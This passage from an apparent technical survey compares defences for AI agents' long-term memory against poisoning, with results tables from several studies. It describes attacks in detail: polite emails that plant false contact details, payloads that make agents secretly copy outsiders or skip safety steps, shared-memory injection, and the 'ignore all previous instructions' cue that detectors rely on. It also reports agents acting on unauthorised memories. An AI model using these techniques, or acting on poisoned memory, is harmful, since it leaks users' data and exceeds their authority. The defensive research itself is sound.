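The result for the example candidates depends on how the judge reads the vulnerability item. The guidance gives the lowest score to a memory that "could change agent behavior", but any useful memory could do that. The user's vegetarian diet, for example, is stored to change which restaurants the assistant suggests. Elsewhere, Torres and colleagues describe the item more narrowly, as a test of whether content could redirect communications, enable unauthorised actions or leak information. The table shows both readings for (b). For (c), it shows the expected veto and the result if the judge missed the danger.

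| Candidate | s₁ | C | N | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The user is vegetarian, seen as harmless | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes to second judge |
| (b) French, literal reading | 0.0 | not used | not used | not used | Refuse |
| (b) French, narrow reading | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Passes to second judge |
| (c) New address, danger noticed | 0.0 | not used | not used | not used | Refuse |
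| (c) New address, danger missed | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 | Passes to second judge |

Read literally, S3 rejects the user's own request for French, which S2 would store. A trusted source doesn't change this, because the code applies the veto before it looks at the source. A developer could instead apply the veto only to text that didn't come from the user, or multiply vulnerability by distrust of the source, as S2 does. Either change suits a private store better than a shared one.

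In the last row, (c) has a source trust score of 0.0 and an unverifiable claim, and it still clears the limit comfortably. This assumes the judge finds no sensitive data and gives 0.5 for a conflict with one existing memory. An average lets good scores on other items offset a bad one, so most of S3's protection against a false address has to come from the veto. The veto would also refuse a genuine change of address, unless the judge can tell it from a false one.

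The contradiction item requires comparing the candidate with other memories, but the published procedure for S3 lists only the candidate and information about its source as inputs. Without the relevant existing memories, the judge can't detect that the store already contains another address.

### How many attacks got through

Torres and colleagues tested the three policies with the same GhostWriter scenarios, agents and four language models as in their undefended runs. In those runs, the agents stored about 98% of the payloads. They report the results for descriptive payloads, because these were the hardest to detect. The next table shows how many got past each policy. Three of the models ran on their providers' servers, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, ran in compressed form on a workstation.

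| Policy | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | About 97%, about 80% and almost all | Fewer, but it also refused legitimate memories indiscriminately |
| S2 | 71% at best with GPT, about the same as S1 with DeepSeek, 70–84% with Gemini | More than under S1 |
| S3 | 15% on average | 77% |

S2 was not much better than A-MAC, which let through 84% on average and 54% in its best case. This fits the arithmetic above. If V hardly applies to descriptive payloads, the outcome depends on how useful the judge rates them, and those ratings varied by model. With DeepSeek, which already rated the attack emails low, S2's extra questions changed little.

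S3 made a large difference on the three stronger models. Compared with S2, it adds questions about harm and contradiction, a veto and a second judge, but Torres and colleagues didn't test these additions separately. The calculations for candidate (c) suggest that the veto matters most, but confirming this would require a test that removes one part at a time.

Llama's 77% shows that a better checklist doesn't make up for a weak judge. Torres and colleagues think the model struggled with S3's strict format, but they don't explain how the code treated incomplete or badly formatted scores. Some of those admissions could therefore come from error handling rather than the model's assessment of the memory.

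AM-Sentry also has an optional check at retrieval, where another judge reads each memory alongside the user's current request. It drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain directives, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With S3 and this check together, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average, or 20% with Llama, where success means changing the agent's behaviour. Without a defence, roughly 60% of attacks did so. The 15% figure for S3 isn't comparable because it counts payloads stored.

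For the three stronger models, the figures aren't enough to tell how much the retrieval check adds to S3. If about 60% of stored payloads succeed, storing 15% of payloads already brings attack success down to about 9%. This is a rough estimate, because the payloads S3 misses may be more or less effective than average. The check clearly helped the weaker policies, since S1 and S2 performed about equally well once it was in place. It probably helped Llama too, although agents on Llama were also the least likely to act on a poisoned memory in the first place.

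The retrieval check could also mishandle the request for French. Torres and colleagues intend it to keep directives from trusted sources, but it drops any memory that isn't directly relevant to the current request. A language preference applies to every reply rather than to a particular request, so when the user asks about invoices, a strict judge could decide that the preference is irrelevant, and the assistant would answer in English.

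The paper acknowledges two limitations that apply to all of these results. First, Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and leave a systematic search for better ones to future work. A-MAC shows one way to learn weights, though a developer would need labelled attacks as well as labelled useful memories, and the learned weights might fit only the attacks in the sample. Second, the attackers didn't know about the defence. An adaptive attacker who designed the attack around the checklist would probably do better than 15%.

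### What the utility tests could detect

The policies seem to make the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 events, then tested whether they could recall information and use tools correctly, with separate tests for information that stayed the same and information that changed during the week. They scored the answers partly by their overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the agent A-Mem, S3 or the retrieval check lowered this score by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models, and DeepSeek showed only a small reduction under S3. Ratings by a language model followed the same trend, and in several cases S2 did better than no policy. ExpeL's performance seemed to drop more as the policies became stricter, and results with Llama varied a good deal.

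These tests would not show the downside of refusing candidate (b). The 32 events are emails and calendar invitations, including some that announce or move meetings. The description includes no event in which the user tells the assistant how to behave in future, and no test of whether the assistant remembers, so S3 could refuse every such request without lowering its score.

The tests are better at showing whether a policy blocks genuine updates. The week includes extended deadlines, a rescheduled client demonstration and a new room for a daily meeting, and the benchmark is also meant to cover changes in contact details. If S3 had refused most of these, the scores for changed information should have fallen noticeably. However, the scores combine all kinds of events, so they don't show how many genuine changes of address S3 allowed.

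The example events also all come from inside the user's company, and the guidance gives internal contacts a source score of 0.8. The paper's example attack comes from an outside vendor. If the rest of the data has the same pattern, a judge could do well on both the attacks and the utility tests mostly by trusting colleagues and distrusting outsiders. The difficult cases are a supplier whose address has really changed and an attack from someone the company knows. Torres and colleagues include such insiders in their threat model but don't report separate results for them.

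A fairer test for a personal assistant would add genuine updates from outside the company and requests from the user, such as a language, a preferred format or a rule never to book early flights. Developers who plan to use a judge like S3 can write these cases themselves. Until then, the published scores are good evidence that the loss is small for office email, but the result may not hold for other things people ask assistants to remember.

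### Asking only whether the text is an instruction

Some developers may prefer to use an existing prompt-injection detector instead of the checklist. The detector checks whether the text contains an instruction that doesn't belong there, rather than whether the memory is safe. A judge that refused all instructions and accepted everything else would get both (b) and (c) wrong.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to detect prompt injections in the untrusted data that agents read. The model is asked to decide whether the data contains an injected prompt and, if so, to extract the text so that code can remove it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of the prompt for a comparison in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. The question in their version begins "Does the following data contain prompt injection? Output Yes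 or No."

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading data that may contain attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated data and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean data. These attacks were fairly easy to recognise because they told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, imitated a system message or announced an important message.

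GhostWriter's payloads look more like business correspondence. When Torres and colleagues tested PromptArmor on them with a GPT model as the detector, it caught 85% of the directive payloads and 6% of the descriptive ones. They noticed that the model tended to report an injection when the text sounded authoritative. In a sense the model was right to pass the descriptive payloads, since a polite email with a false address gives information, and many readers wouldn't call it prompt injection. S3 refused about 85% of the descriptive payloads on average across the three stronger models, so language models can find something wrong with such text when asked a broader question. The 6% and 85% figures for descriptive payloads aren't perfectly comparable, because S3 can refuse a memory for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as having no clear use.

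Wang and colleagues found that detecting attacks can depend heavily on obvious wording. One benchmark had two versions of the same attacks, one of which added a sentence telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, cut attack success on GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1% when that sentence was present, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when it was absent.

The size of the model matters here, as it did with AM-Sentry. Shi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean data, and with its reasoning mode on it missed 75.71% of attacks. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.59% of attacks, or 15.78% with reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors. GPT-3.5, an older model, missed 60.24% of attacks when the prompt didn't define prompt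 injection. With a definition, it missed 15.74% but wrongly flagged 11.24% of clean data. A judge prompt that relies on a technical term should probably define it, at least for weaker models.

The other tool that Torres and colleagues tried, DataFilter, had a detection rate of 0% on all their payloads, directive and descriptive. This figure needs some caution because DataFilter doesn't give verdicts. It is a Llama 3.1 8B model that Wang and colleagues trained to take the user's request and some untrusted data, and to return the data without any injected instructions. Getting a detection rate from it requires comparing the text before and after filtering, and Torres and colleagues don't explain how they did this. They may have counted a payload as detected if DataFilter changed anything, or only if it removed the harmful part. Either way, a score of zero means that the harmful part of every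 payload survived, but it doesn't show whether the filter would have flagged the payloads if it could give a verdict.

DataFilter's failure to catch the directive payloads is more surprising than its failure to catch the descriptive ones. Wang and colleagues assumed that all prompt injections use imperative sentences, and a false statement of fact doesn't. The directive payloads do contain commands, but DataFilter may have missed them because the injected text in its training data was an instruction from an unrelated task. GhostWriter's commands concern the user's own clients and emails, so they look as though they belong. In tests with stronger attacks, Wang and colleagues also found that injections got through when they were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task.

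DataFilter's performance also depends on the user request it receives with the data. An early version that Wang and colleagues trained without the request stopped every AgentDojo attack, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless items such as those on a to-do list. The final version can keep such items because it receives the request. It works poorly when the request is very long, so developers have to pass it a short one. Torres and colleagues don't mention what request they gave DataFilter, and the choice isn't obvious in their setting because their agents process incoming email automatically, so an email can reach long-term memory before the user has asked for anything. When a memory comes from a conversation, the judge can use what the user said.

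## Checking a candidate memory against what the user said

In a session check, the judge receives the conversation along with the candidate memory and determines whether the user's own words support that memory. This question is narrower than whether the memory is safe, and the transcript often contains enough evidence to answer it.

### The steps

The judge receives the candidate and the transcript, in which every turn carries a source label: user, assistant or tool. The software that handled the text must set these labels, since an email can contain a line made to look like a message from the user. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, treat such a line as part of the email, whatever it claims about its author. The check then runs as follows:

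1. The judge finds the passage that best supports the candidate and returns the turn number with an exact quotation, or reports that there is none.
2. Ordinary code confirms that the quotation occurs in that turn.
3. The judge decides whether the passage implies the candidate.
4. Code looks up who wrote the turn and applies the admission rule.

Step 2 guards against invented quotations. *CoEM* (2026), a memory design for reasoning over long texts, has the same requirement, and when a fact combines several passages, it requires a citation to each one.

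Step 3 is to check the whole candidate, including the links between its parts. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". A transcript that mentions a move and a new job doesn't support this unless it also connects the two. *MemTxn* (2026) does this step in code, without a language model. The code accepts a value only if all the value's content words appear in the cited text in the same order, which catches a swapped name or an added "not". But the value can leave out words from the cited text, so "vegetarian" would pass as the user's diet if the cited text were "my brother is vegetarian".

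Step 4 depends on the message that establishes the complete claim. If the user asks whether a colleague has moved, the question supplies the topic and the name, but only the email supplies the address. Zhan and colleagues divided the work this way in the labelling experiment described earlier. About 0.6% of the labels gave a memory more authority than its source allowed, and about 0.7% gave it less.

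### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the user | The user says "I am vegetarian" | Store |
| Confirmed by the user | The assistant reads out a supplier's new number, asks whether to save it, and the user agrees | Store |
| Inferred | The user mentions choir practice, and the candidate says the user sings | Store, marked as an inference |
| Found only in tool or assistant text | An email gives a colleague's new address | Refuse, or store with limits on its use |
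| Unsupported | The candidate gives a job title that nobody mentioned | Refuse |

Published schemes divide some of these outcomes differently. Zhan and colleagues put the first two under one label and separate assistant text from tool text. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes entries with no basis in the conversation from inferences that go too far, such as recording an anxiety disorder because the user complained of stress at work. So the third outcome needs a limit. A wrong inference about singing does little harm, but an inference about health, money or permissions should probably not be saved until the user says it outright.

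The user stated both (a), the vegetarian diet, and (b), the request for French. AM-Sentry's strictest policy could reject (b) for being an instruction, but this check doesn't depend on how (b) is worded. For (c), the colleague's new address, the judge finds two supporting passages, one in the email and one in the assistant's summary of it. The user wrote neither, so the check catches (c) without assessing how the note sounds or whether the address is real.

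Refusing every claim in the fourth row would also lose genuine updates that arrive by email, so several designs store these claims and restrict what the agent may do with them.

### Storing a claim with its source

This approach works only if the system stores the source with the memory, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people recall past conversations, keeps the speaker's name, the original words, a summary and a pointer to the transcript in each record, so the user can see what a memory is based on.

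Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further by giving different kinds of record different roles. Their system, MemIR, stores verbatim passages as evidence and names, dates and topics as search aids. Only claims, which a language model writes from the passages, may serve as facts, and each must link to at least one passage. When a search returns a passage or a name, the system follows the link to a claim and discards any result that isn't linked to one.

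With GPT-4.1-mini, MemIR averaged 48.26 on BEAM-100K, which has ten kinds of questions about 100,000-token histories. The best competing system averaged 40.68. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people, MemIR led on three of four question types but trailed on questions that combine several facts (70.2 against 74.8). Both tests measured accuracy without an attacker. The required link wouldn't stop (c) either, because a sentence in an email is a valid passage to link to.

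SAFE-Mem adds the missing restriction. Li and colleagues rank claims by how far they bind the agent, from description through attribute, preference and rule to permission. Each claim has a kind on this scale and an authority, which is the highest kind its source may establish. The user's own turns can establish anything, while an email, web page or file can establish only a description. The claim then counts at the lower of the two:

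effective level = min(kind, authority)

The address in (c) would normally be an attribute, but it counts as a description because it came from an email. The assistant can report the address if the user asks what the email said, but can't rely on it if the user asks the assistant to write to the colleague. A second check refuses any tool call whose recipient appears only in low-level entries like this one and not in the user's request.

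Li and colleagues tested this against attacks by loading every case in MPBench, the attack set by Dash and colleagues, into one user's memory and asking the follow-up questions with four models. The table gives the range across the models. A-MemGuard compares retrieved memories with one another, and TMA-NM allows or blocks the agent's use of an entry based on the entry's origin.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Explicit requests remembered | Mere suggestions not asserted as fact |
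|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% | 35.1–45.8% |
| A-MemGuard | 7.1–41.0% | 56.2–73.5% | 37.3–64.0% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% | 94.7–98.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% | 48.4–51.4% |

TMA-NM blocked slightly more attacks than SAFE-Mem on three of the four models, but it lost nearly everything the user had asked the assistant to remember. SAFE-Mem's lead on that measure may be partly due to its larger input, since it retrieved four claims and up to four passages for each question, while the other defences retrieved four facts. The last column shows a weakness of SAFE-Mem: in about half of the harmless cases where a document only suggested something about the user, SAFE-Mem's answer stated it as fact.

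The way a memory shows its source also affects whether the agent acts on it. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim that the user had never authorised and a task that invited them to act on it. The models acted on it in 50.3% of cases when the note gave no source, and in 40.5% when the note's wording gave the source. A separate field with the correct source label lowered the rate to 5.8%, and the label and the wording together lowered it to 2.7%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at around half. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases with the label alone, so it is safer for code to enforce the label than to rely on the model to follow it.

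A method that needs less compute would skip the search for a supporting passage and give every memory the label of the least trusted source in the session. Zhan and colleagues tried this too, and both prohibited and legitimate actions fell to 5.1%.

### How often stored memories lack support

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of simulated conversations with 20 users, with about 15,000 reference memories and 3,500 questions. No system tested scored above 62% for the accuracy of its stored memories. The benchmark also tests the fourth outcome, using conversations in which the assistant mentions something false but plausible about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. With histories of about 160,000 tokens, the systems ignored between 44.94% and 80.78% of these false statements.

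When Chen and colleagues padded the histories to a million tokens with irrelevant dialogue, the share of false statements that Mem0 ignored rose to 87.65%, but it found only 3.23% of the memories it should have stored. MemOS still found 81.90% of those memories but ignored only 28.85% of the false statements. A session check could in principle let a system store more correct memories without also storing more false ones, because it removes statements based on who made them.

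It is less certain whether the check can also remove distorted memories. Liu and Zhao had three mid-sized open models judge 391 memories written by real extraction pipelines, 78 of which lacked adequate support in the conversation. They compared three versions of the check. In the first, the models saw only the passages that the extraction model had cited. In the second, they also saw up to twelve more passages found by keyword search. In the third, they saw the wider history and assessed each part of the memory separately. Each cell gives the share of unsupported memories admitted, then the share of valid ones kept.

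| Judge | Cited passages | Wider history | Wider history, part by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 90.1% | 76.9% / 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% / 83.7% | 76.9% / 97.1% | 59.0% / 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% / 94.6% | 89.7% / 97.4% | 88.5% / 97.4% |

All nine versions accepted most of the unsupported memories. These were mainly subtle distortions by the extraction model, with no attacker involved. For example, one memory said a woman was building a sports academy when she only hoped to found one. Stronger models might do better, but compared with the labelling results of Zhan and colleagues, language models seem much better at identifying who made a claim than at deciding whether a passage fully supports it. This is fairly good for security, because step 4 catches (c) even if step 3 is lenient.

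Long sessions make step 3 harder. In Liu and Zhao's sample, the cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories from one source and 51.0% from the other, and searching further back found enough evidence for about 60% of these. A judge that reads only the cited turn will therefore reject many true memories. But more evidence can also lead a judge to accept invalid ones. When the history contained several plausible facts and nothing connecting them, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid combinations. Replacing the plausible facts with irrelevant ones cut the acceptance of invalid memories from 65–88% to 0–10%.

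Splitting a memory into more parts doesn't reliably solve this. Liu and Zhao asked the judges to verify four extra points, all true, about valid memories. Gemma's admission rate dropped from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. A developer who adds questions to the check needs to set the threshold again for each model.

### Records of what the agent did

Some memories describe the agent's own work, such as a note that it has already validated an invoice. The user's words can't confirm that this happened, and the agent's notes can't either if an attacker wrote them. In an attack called FARMA, someone who can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, plants notes claiming that a required safety step is complete, so the agent skips it. SENTINEL, the defence published with the attack, looks for suspicious wording. In *Proof-of-Execution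 Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) had a language model reword the notes, and SENTINEL then gave almost no protection.

Their alternative, PoEM, doesn't use the notes. Whenever the agent's trusted code runs a safety step, it logs the step and its subject. A keyed cryptographic code links each log entry to the one before, so an attacker without the key can't forge or change an entry undetected. If the agent proposes to skip a step, ordinary code looks for a matching entry and runs the step if there is none.

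Rahman and Kim compared the defences on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, in three scenarios: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The table shows the range across the models for reworded notes. A skip is legitimate if the step had actually taken place.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–100% | 99–100% |
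| SENTINEL | 43–99% | 66–67% |
| Detector of unusual entries | 43–85% | 100% |
| Signature of an authorised writer | 44–99% | 98–100% |
| Always run the step | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 99–100% |

The signatures failed because the compromised plugin was an authorised writer, so its false notes carried valid signatures. PoEM's 0% result follows almost directly from its design, since code overrides every skip that the log doesn't support. Its other results are more informative. PoEM preserved legitimate skips and withstood three attacks designed against it: a forged log entry, a genuine entry about a different subject, and a note claiming that the source was exempt from validation. It also added 1.46 milliseconds per check with 1,000 entries, compared with roughly 1.2 seconds for a model call.

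PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it. Unless the developer adds an expiry date, an old entry also justifies a skip indefinitely, even if the data has changed. The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and all three models are old. PoEM acts when the agent makes a decision, but a judge could check the same log earlier and reject any candidate memory that reports a step the log doesn't contain.

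### Pasted text and documents the user wants kept

A source label records how text arrived, not necessarily who wrote it. Suppose the user pastes the email behind (c) into the chat and asks for a summary. The false address is now in a user turn, so the check would classify it as stated by the user. SAFE-Mem would also treat the pasted text as coming through the user's channel, and its effective level would be high enough for the assistant to send mail to the address. Dash and colleagues recommend keeping outside content separate from authenticated user input when the agent decides what to store, but pasting mixes the two.

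The chat software could record pasted blocks and attachments as a separate source, but this would miss text that the user retyped or dictated. The judge could also look for signs of quotation, such as an email header, but the result would depend on wording that the attacker controls.

Requests to remember a document are harder, because the user wants the assistant to store someone else's words. Li and colleagues first have a language model read only the user's sentences to see whether they ask the assistant to keep something, and what kind of thing. If the user asks it to keep the settings in a document, only the claims that the request refers to gain authority, and only up to the kind requested. A line in the document that grants a permission gains no authority. A false value among the settings would still get through, since the user asked for the settings and may not have read each one.

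Confirmation needs similar care, because some MPBench attacks take effect only after the user says "yes". A session check can identify which question the "yes" answered, and should count it as confirmation only if the assistant had stated the content to be stored. Otherwise the user may have agreed to something else.

### Labels lost in later rewriting

A check made when a memory is written doesn't cover later changes, and many systems go on to merge, shorten and update their entries. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0 loses the source of a fact when it updates the entry and Memobase deletes the sources, while Supermemory and Hindsight keep a link to the source. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it's worth confirming against the current products.

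Summarising doubtful text can give it more weight. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that weights memories by source at retrieval, with 0.9 for summaries of past episodes, 0.7 for user input and 0.4 for tool results. Including a claim from a tool result in a summary would more than double its weight.

Rewriting memories also changes their meaning. When Liu and Zhao repeatedly consolidated memories with Gemma, the share with altered timing rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share in which a plan or possibility had changed status rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that Mem0 and LangMem turned a tentative remark about a colleague's promotion into a flat statement in every trial, while a store that kept the original words never did. Agents that controlled access then mostly acted on the flat statement whether or not it named a source,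 but were far more cautious when the memory contained a word like "probably". The scenarios were small and constructed, but the result agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that source information in a note's wording has only a modest effect.

CoEM requires any rewritten or merged entry to pass verification against the source again. If the source text is no longer available, the system may only keep the old entry unchanged or delete it. Li and colleagues instead give each claim the lowest authority of any text present when the model extracted it, and apply the same rule to the assistant's own answers when they return to memory.

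Neither rule helps when a correct memory goes out of date. In Kwon's sessions without an attacker, someone mentioned a promotion that was real at the time, but the memory store never recorded its later reversal. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Checking the memory against the session would have approved it, and only an outside source, such as a staff directory, could show that the promotion had been reversed.

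### When the user is the attacker

This check assumes that the user is honest. In a query-only injection against a shared memory bank, the attacker writes ordinary user turns. The labels are correct, the quotation is exact, and the passage may well imply the candidate, in which case the check returns "stated by the user" and the system stores the entry for everyone.

Recording which user said something helps here, and SAFE-Mem does this with its third label, scope. A user's statements have authority only over that user, so another user's agent may report them but may not rely on them. Li and colleagues tested this rule on a medical records agent, using GPT-4o-mini, against the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, and no attack executed.

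The rule also removes part of the benefit of sharing a memory bank, since one user's solved problem can no longer serve as an example for the next. An operator who wants to keep that benefit has to decide whose records may guide other people's tasks. Limiting scope also doesn't protect against a hijacked account, because the attacker's messages carry the victim's authority.

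## Rewriting a candidate as a neutral statement

A judge model can store a candidate memory, refuse it, or restate it as a plain declarative sentence. If it restates the memory, the system stores the new sentence and discards the original wording. The restatement is meant to keep the text's claims and remove any instructions to the assistant.

The extraction model has usually already rewritten the source, so a second rewrite may change little. Rewriting matters more for agents that save text as it arrives. Letta, one of the agents that Torres and colleagues attacked with GhostWriter, stores whole interactions, so the attacker's sentences reach its memory intact.

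### Bare and attributed statements

A bare statement gives only the claim, while an attributed statement also gives the claim's origin and, ideally, its date. The table shows both forms for the three example candidates and for an email containing an instruction to the assistant to copy an outsider on messages to clients.

| Original | Bare statement | Attributed statement |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The user's remark "I am vegetarian" | The user is vegetarian. | The user said on 3 March that they are vegetarian. |
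| (b) The user's request "always answer me in French" | The user prefers answers in French. | The user asked on 3 March for every answer in French. |
| (c) An email with a colleague's new address | The colleague's address is X. | An email received on 3 March gives the colleague's address as X. |
| An email that orders the assistant to copy an outsider | The outsider receives copies of client messages. | An email received on 3 March asks the assistant to copy an outsider on client messages. |

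Both forms remove the commanding tone, any urgency, and usually any hidden characters. The bare form also removes the sender, which makes the last row hardly safer than the original. An outsider's order now reads like a description of how the office works, and an assistant that follows office practice would still copy the outsider. Candidate (c) contained no command, so the bare form removes the only warning, the sender, and leaves the false address.

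The attributed form keeps that warning if the origin is correct. A developer can have the model write only the claim and use ordinary code to add the origin and date from the source label, so hostile text can't change the recorded origin. The date also helps when the store holds two addresses for the same person.

Both forms keep the user's request for French, but "always" has become "prefers". This change matters more when the user sets a limit. If the user says "never send an email without showing me first" and the stored memory is "the user likes to review emails", the assistant may treat a rule as a habit. The attributed form is better here because it can report the request in a declarative sentence without weakening it. A rewriting model told to remove every instruction might drop the request altogether, as the early version of DataFilter did with items in to-do lists.

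The judge should also inspect each candidate before it is rewritten. Detectors such as PromptArmor catch commands far more often than polite falsehoods, so a judge that reads only the neutral version misses the command wording that is the clearest sign of an attack.

### Authority collapse

Zhan and colleagues call the loss of origin authority collapse. A memory system keeps a claim but drops the information about its source that limited what the agent could do with it. In their scheme, each claim has a label, and a policy lists the uses that the label permits. The system makes a false upgrade when the stored text implies a use outside that list:

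implied uses ⊄ permitted uses

A calendar tool, for instance, can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. Even a true claim can be given more authority than its source has. Zhan and colleagues call it "authority laundering" when someone exploits this deliberately.

The AuthMem-Bench benchmark starts from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms and adds seven kinds of claim to each, giving the 350 pairs described earlier. Each claim appears in a short added episode with a user request, a tool call, a result and a reply. The two versions in a pair differ only in who makes the claim.

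All seven extraction prompts required concise declarative sentences, so the benchmark is also a large test of what happens when models turn conversations into neutral statements. It measures how often a claim's origin survives the rewriting, and in 48 of the 49 combinations of prompt and model, at least one unconfirmed claim ended up as a plain fact. The benchmark has no version that stores the original wording, so it can't show whether the declarative form is safer than a verbatim copy.

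The next table pools the seven models for each adapted prompt, using the counts that Zhan and colleagues published.

| Prompt | Unconfirmed claims stored | Of those, stored as plain facts | Users' own claims stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 33.9% | 47.3% | 62.4% |
| Mem0, additive | 34.2% | 50.1% | 72.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.2% | 72.1% | 62.6% |
| Letta | 30.2% | 72.7% | 59.6% |
| Minimal baseline | 25.3% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
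| Mem0, classic | 8.0% | 94.9% | 59.6% |
| Baseline told to leave out sources | 17.1% | 95.7% | 56.3% |

The share of plain facts was lowest with the two prompts that mention the problem. LangMem's prompt includes an instruction to add caveats, and the additive Mem0 prompt includes one to attribute claims correctly. These instructions help a good deal, but about half of the stored claims still lost their origin. LangMem's result ranged from 26.1% with GPT-5.4 mini to 62.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

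With the more explicit instructions described earlier, which required the model to store a marked claim and preserve its source, only 12.0% of the stored unconfirmed claims became plain facts. The figure was 0.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro but 37.0% with GPT-5.4 mini, which had done best with LangMem's prompt. One reason may be that GPT-5.4 mini stored only 69 of the 350 unconfirmed claims under LangMem, but 281 when the prompt required it to. A developer who relies on attribution in the text should therefore test the particular model, with claims that it would actually store.

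A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether each memory had kept its origin. Zhan and colleagues had a second model recheck 8,686 verdicts, chosen to include the difficult ones, and the two models agreed on 84.57%. A third model judged the disagreements. Taking the majority verdict changed only 0.57% of all 44,100 verdicts, so errors by the judge probably don't explain the main result. But each combination ran only once, and all the conversations come from customer service.

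### Which claims lose their origin, and whether agents notice

The results varied widely with the kind of claim. In the table below, the first column of figures comes from the extraction test and covers all unconfirmed claims, including those the models didn't store. The other two columns come from a separate test in which the researchers gave agents a ready-made memory and a task that invited them to act on it.

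| Claim that the user never confirmed | Became a plain fact or rule | Agent acted on bare text | Agent acted on attributed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report about the user | 39.1% | 52.3% | 45.4% |
| Procedure from an outside source | 34.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| Outside claim about operations | 16.6% | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| Tool evidence mixed with the user's words | 16.0% | 49.4% | 46.9% |
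| Suggestion by the assistant | 13.0% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Suggestion from an outside source | 3.3% | 48.3% | 19.4% |
| Option that a tool reported | 2.4% | 43.7% | 26.9% |

Reports about the user and outside procedures lost their origin most often, and these are the kinds closest to the false address and the order to copy an outsider. Attribution lowered the share of cases in which agents acted by only 6.9 percentage points for reports and 4.9 for procedures. A sentence that attributes a fact to a third party still supplies the missing fact, and the agents often used it. Attribution worked much better when the sentence made it obvious that the user hadn't chosen something, as with an outside suggestion. In the labelling experiment described earlier, reports and procedures also accounted for 47 of the 59 prohibited actions that the agent took without labels.

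Attribution did help with the user's own statements. For facts about the user, such as a home city, agents completed 51.1% of legitimate tasks with a bare memory and 70.0% when the memory also recorded that the user had stated the fact. A vague warning was much less useful. When Zhan and colleagues kept the bare text and added a note that memories might be distorted or unreliable, prohibited actions fell to 26.2%, but legitimate ones also fell, to 26.1%, because the note gave the agents no way to tell the two apart.

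For requests like (b), the models stored 80.9% of the standing rules that users stated themselves and 85.7% of the preferences. Agents given a user's rule as a declarative sentence took the required action 58.0% of the time, while agents with no memory never did. So agents can still act on a request stored as a neutral sentence, although the test doesn't show whether more forceful wording would have worked better.

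All of this covers a single round of storage. An attribution written into the sentence must also survive every later merge and summary, and the consolidation tests by Liu and Zhao suggest that it often won't.

### Commands and facts in the GhostWriter tests

GhostWriter gives some idea of what removing a command achieves, because Torres and colleagues wrote a directive and a descriptive version of each of their 16 scenarios. In one published pair, the directive email orders the agent to copy an outside address on client correspondence. The descriptive one introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records and politely asks the reader to include her. A model asked to neutralise the first email might well write something close to the second.

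The scenarios have four goals:

- Integrity corruption misleads the agent into wrong answers or actions.
- Sensitive information leakage makes it disclose the user's private information.
- Covert exfiltration makes it secretly send an outsider information about the user's activities.
- Scope escalation makes it act beyond what the user has allowed.

With directive wording, integrity corruption and covert exfiltration changed the agents' behaviour most often, reaching 100% in some combinations with three of the four models, and leakage did so least often. With descriptive wording, leakage worked about as often as integrity corruption and exfiltration, while scope escalation worked much less often. Torres and colleagues explain that scope escalation requires the agent to break a limit, such as never sending an email without review, and that agents tend to treat a polite suggestion to break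 it as optional. For integrity corruption and exfiltration, descriptive wording lowered the rates with Llama but had mixed effects with the other models.

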